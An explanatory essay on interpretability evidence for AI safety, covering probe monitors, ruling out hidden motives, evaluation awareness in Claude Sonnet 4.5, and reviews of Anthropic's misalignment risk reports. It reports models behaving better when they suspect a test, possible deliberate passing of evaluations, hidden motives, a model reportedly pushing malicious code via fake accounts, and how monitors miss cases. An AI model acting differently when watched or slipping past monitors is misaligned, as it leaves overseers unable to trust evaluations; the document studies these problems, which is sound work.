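Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real goal. The general argument behind their objection also has four steps.

1. If a readout has no effect on a behaviour, it predicts the behaviour only because something else links the two, such as a common cause or a quirk of the test prompts.
2. Accuracy on test data measures how strong the link was under the conditions that produced the data. It does not reveal what the link is.
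3. The link may weaken when conditions change. Someone who does not know what it is cannot say in advance which changes matter.
4. Safety work often concerns conditions that nobody has sampled, such as future models and rare situations. Causal knowledge can give a reason to expect a tool to keep working there.

In the small model with two activations, h₂ predicts the model's answer 84% of the time because both depend on the concept c. If the standard deviation of the noise in h₁ rises from 1 to 2, the accuracy of h₂ falls to 69%, although h₂ itself behaves as before. The sign of h₁, which determines the answer, still predicts it every time. Someone who knows how the model computes its answer can work out the 69% figure without any new data.

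But this calculation requires knowing the whole model. An experiment showing only that h₁ affects the answer and h₂ does not would give a reason to trust h₁ more, but not enough information to predict the fall to 69%. Causal findings can also fail to transfer. Sakata and colleagues' steering, for example, lost much of its effect when a single map was used for all five domains. If a developer can collect data from the new conditions, measuring the tool's accuracy there is simpler than predicting it from a theory. The causal reply therefore matters most where such data are unavailable.

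Some critics object to the pragmatic position as a research strategy. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if interpretability methods must beat baselines that need no access to activations, only work that passes that test will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. In the online discussion of the Google DeepMind post, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. This disagreement is about how to divide research effort, and settling it would not change what a particular tool can do.

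### Matching the evidence to the use

How much causal evidence a tool needs depends on what someone does with its output.

| Use | Evidence needed | Optional | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging cases for review | Predictive accuracy on realistic traffic, and a gain over the best alternative | Causal relevance | Harmful cases pass unnoticed after the traffic changes |
| Changing behaviour | Causal relevance to that behaviour, and a gain over prompting or training | Predictive accuracy | The behaviour returns on new prompts, or other behaviour changes too |
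| Vouching that a model lacks a bad motive | Predictive accuracy for that kind of motive, and causal evidence that the motive would affect the readout | A gain over other methods | A model with the motive gets a clean result |

A monitor that flags cases can rely on a correlate because a person or another model checks each flagged case before anyone acts on it. The monitor also does not have to catch everything. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), argues that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence among several if it has some signal and its errors differ from those of the other layers.

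It is hard to notice when such a monitor stops working. The monitor described earlier catches 90 of the 100 harmful interactions in a million, so a reviewer who reads 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged interactions can expect to find 0.1 missed cases. If the catch rate drops to 50%, the expected number rises to 0.5, and the reviewer will probably still find nothing. Developers can plant test attacks instead, but only attacks that somebody has thought of. Knowing what a probe responds to helps them choose tests. For example, the suspicion that lie detectors were responding to obedience led von Klinski and colleagues to test them on correct answers that broke an instruction. Training a model against a readout, or selecting models by it, can also make the readout stop tracking its target.

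A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to measure how the edit affects that behaviour on new prompts and check for side effects. A direction that detects a behaviour well may not change it when used for steering, as the comparisons of probes and steering directions showed. The developer does not need to know how the model normally produces the behaviour. For example, a ROME edit can change a fact at a layer that never stored it. Researchers who steer a model to learn about it do need that knowledge, because they have to know why the behaviour changed.

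Showing that a model has no hidden motive is much harder. A model with a hidden motive may behave well in every test, so there may be no labelled examples on which to measure a tool's accuracy. Researchers can implant motives in test models, but motives that arise naturally may look different in the activations. Relying on a tool that finds no motive therefore means assuming that a motive would have affected what the tool measures, which is a causal claim that needs its own evidence. The tool doesn't have to outperform other methods, because a negative result from a sensitive tool is still evidence that the model has no hidden motive, even if another method provides equally good evidence.

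Finding a bad motive in a model is easier than ruling one out. For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad motive, and a tool detects such motives 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or 57%, while a clean result lowers it to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.855), or about 4.5%. If the 60% was measured on implanted motives and the tool detects only 10% of natural ones, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.5%.

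The pragmatic side does not claim that its tools can show that a model is aligned. Nanda expects interpretability to be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). According to Wiblin's podcast summary, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether current tools can show alignment than about whether more ambitious research could eventually make this possible.

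### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It became a practical problem in 2025, when Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Henry summarises the results from the system card, Anthropic's description of the model and its safety tests. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into them. It also said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios.

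Finding no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios is a good result if the model would act the same way outside a test. Even then, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, since a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent scenarios without a misaligned action. The model's suspicion that it was being tested raised a bigger doubt, which more scenarios of the same kind could not resolve.

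Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might carry this awareness. Some came from very simple contrasts, such as Henry's example of one sentence that introduces a scenario as fictional and another that introduces it as real. The researchers then steered the model away from awareness and reran the tests. The model voiced suspicion less often, and with some directions it took misaligned actions in up to 8% to 9% of cases, although most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect. The previous model took misaligned actions in about 11% of cases.

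This is evidence that the perfect score depended partly on something these directions affect. Google DeepMind treats the case as a model for pragmatic research, because a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, SAEs did not improve on it, and nobody needed a full account of the model. The model's outputs already showed that it suspected tests, so nobody needed to read its activations to notice this. Steering added some evidence of how the model might behave without the suspicion. The alternative would be to write scenarios realistic enough to avoid suspicion, which Google DeepMind considers very difficult, at least in the long term.

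People who accept these results still disagree about what they show. Google DeepMind wrote that the model had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers, by Henry's account, thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming. The steering result cannot decide between these accounts, because misaligned actions should return under either one when the recognition weakens. One could test them by repeating the steering with a prompt that restates the principles, which should keep misaligned actions rare if recognition works as a reminder, but help less if the model behaves well only to pass.

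The effect could also come from something else the edit changes. A direction that separates "fictional" from "real" may also encode how serious the consequences seem, or whether the model takes the details of a story literally. The test with random directions shows that not every edit of the same size has this effect, but it doesn't rule out side effects specific to these directions. Google DeepMind calls such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. A stricter control would use directions for unrelated properties, scaled to disturb neutral text as much as the tested directions do.

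The model might also have mentioned its suspicion less often without being less suspicious, so the drop in stated awareness would not confirm that the edit worked as the researchers intended. If some awareness remained after steering, the model's rate of misaligned actions without any awareness could be higher than the measured rate.

Luck is a less likely explanation, but the highest of several results will usually be somewhat above the true rate. Suppose each steered run covered 100 independent scenarios and the true rate was 3% in every run. A single run would have about a 1% chance of producing eight or more misaligned actions, but the chance that at least one of ten runs would do so is about 10%. The 8% to 9% figure is the highest rate the researchers produced by steering, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

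According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation.

### How developers and evaluators weigh the evidence now

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. It had aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not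 yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One reason for the change is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes activation monitors more valuable as an additional source of evidence, but no more accurate, and people have less text to check them against.

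The team also investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its context drove a decision. These are causal questions, so a tool that is good enough for flagging transcripts may not be good enough for answering them. Given CHIVE's null result, output from verbalisers and SAEs needs support from interventions before it can explain an incident.

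AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Such monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review, and a correlate may be enough for that. But AISI cautions that many of the techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

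In March, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

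Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several kinds of evidence to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and an alignment assessment. It argues separately that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

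In October, METR contributors Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment part of that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto it, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions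 did not change.
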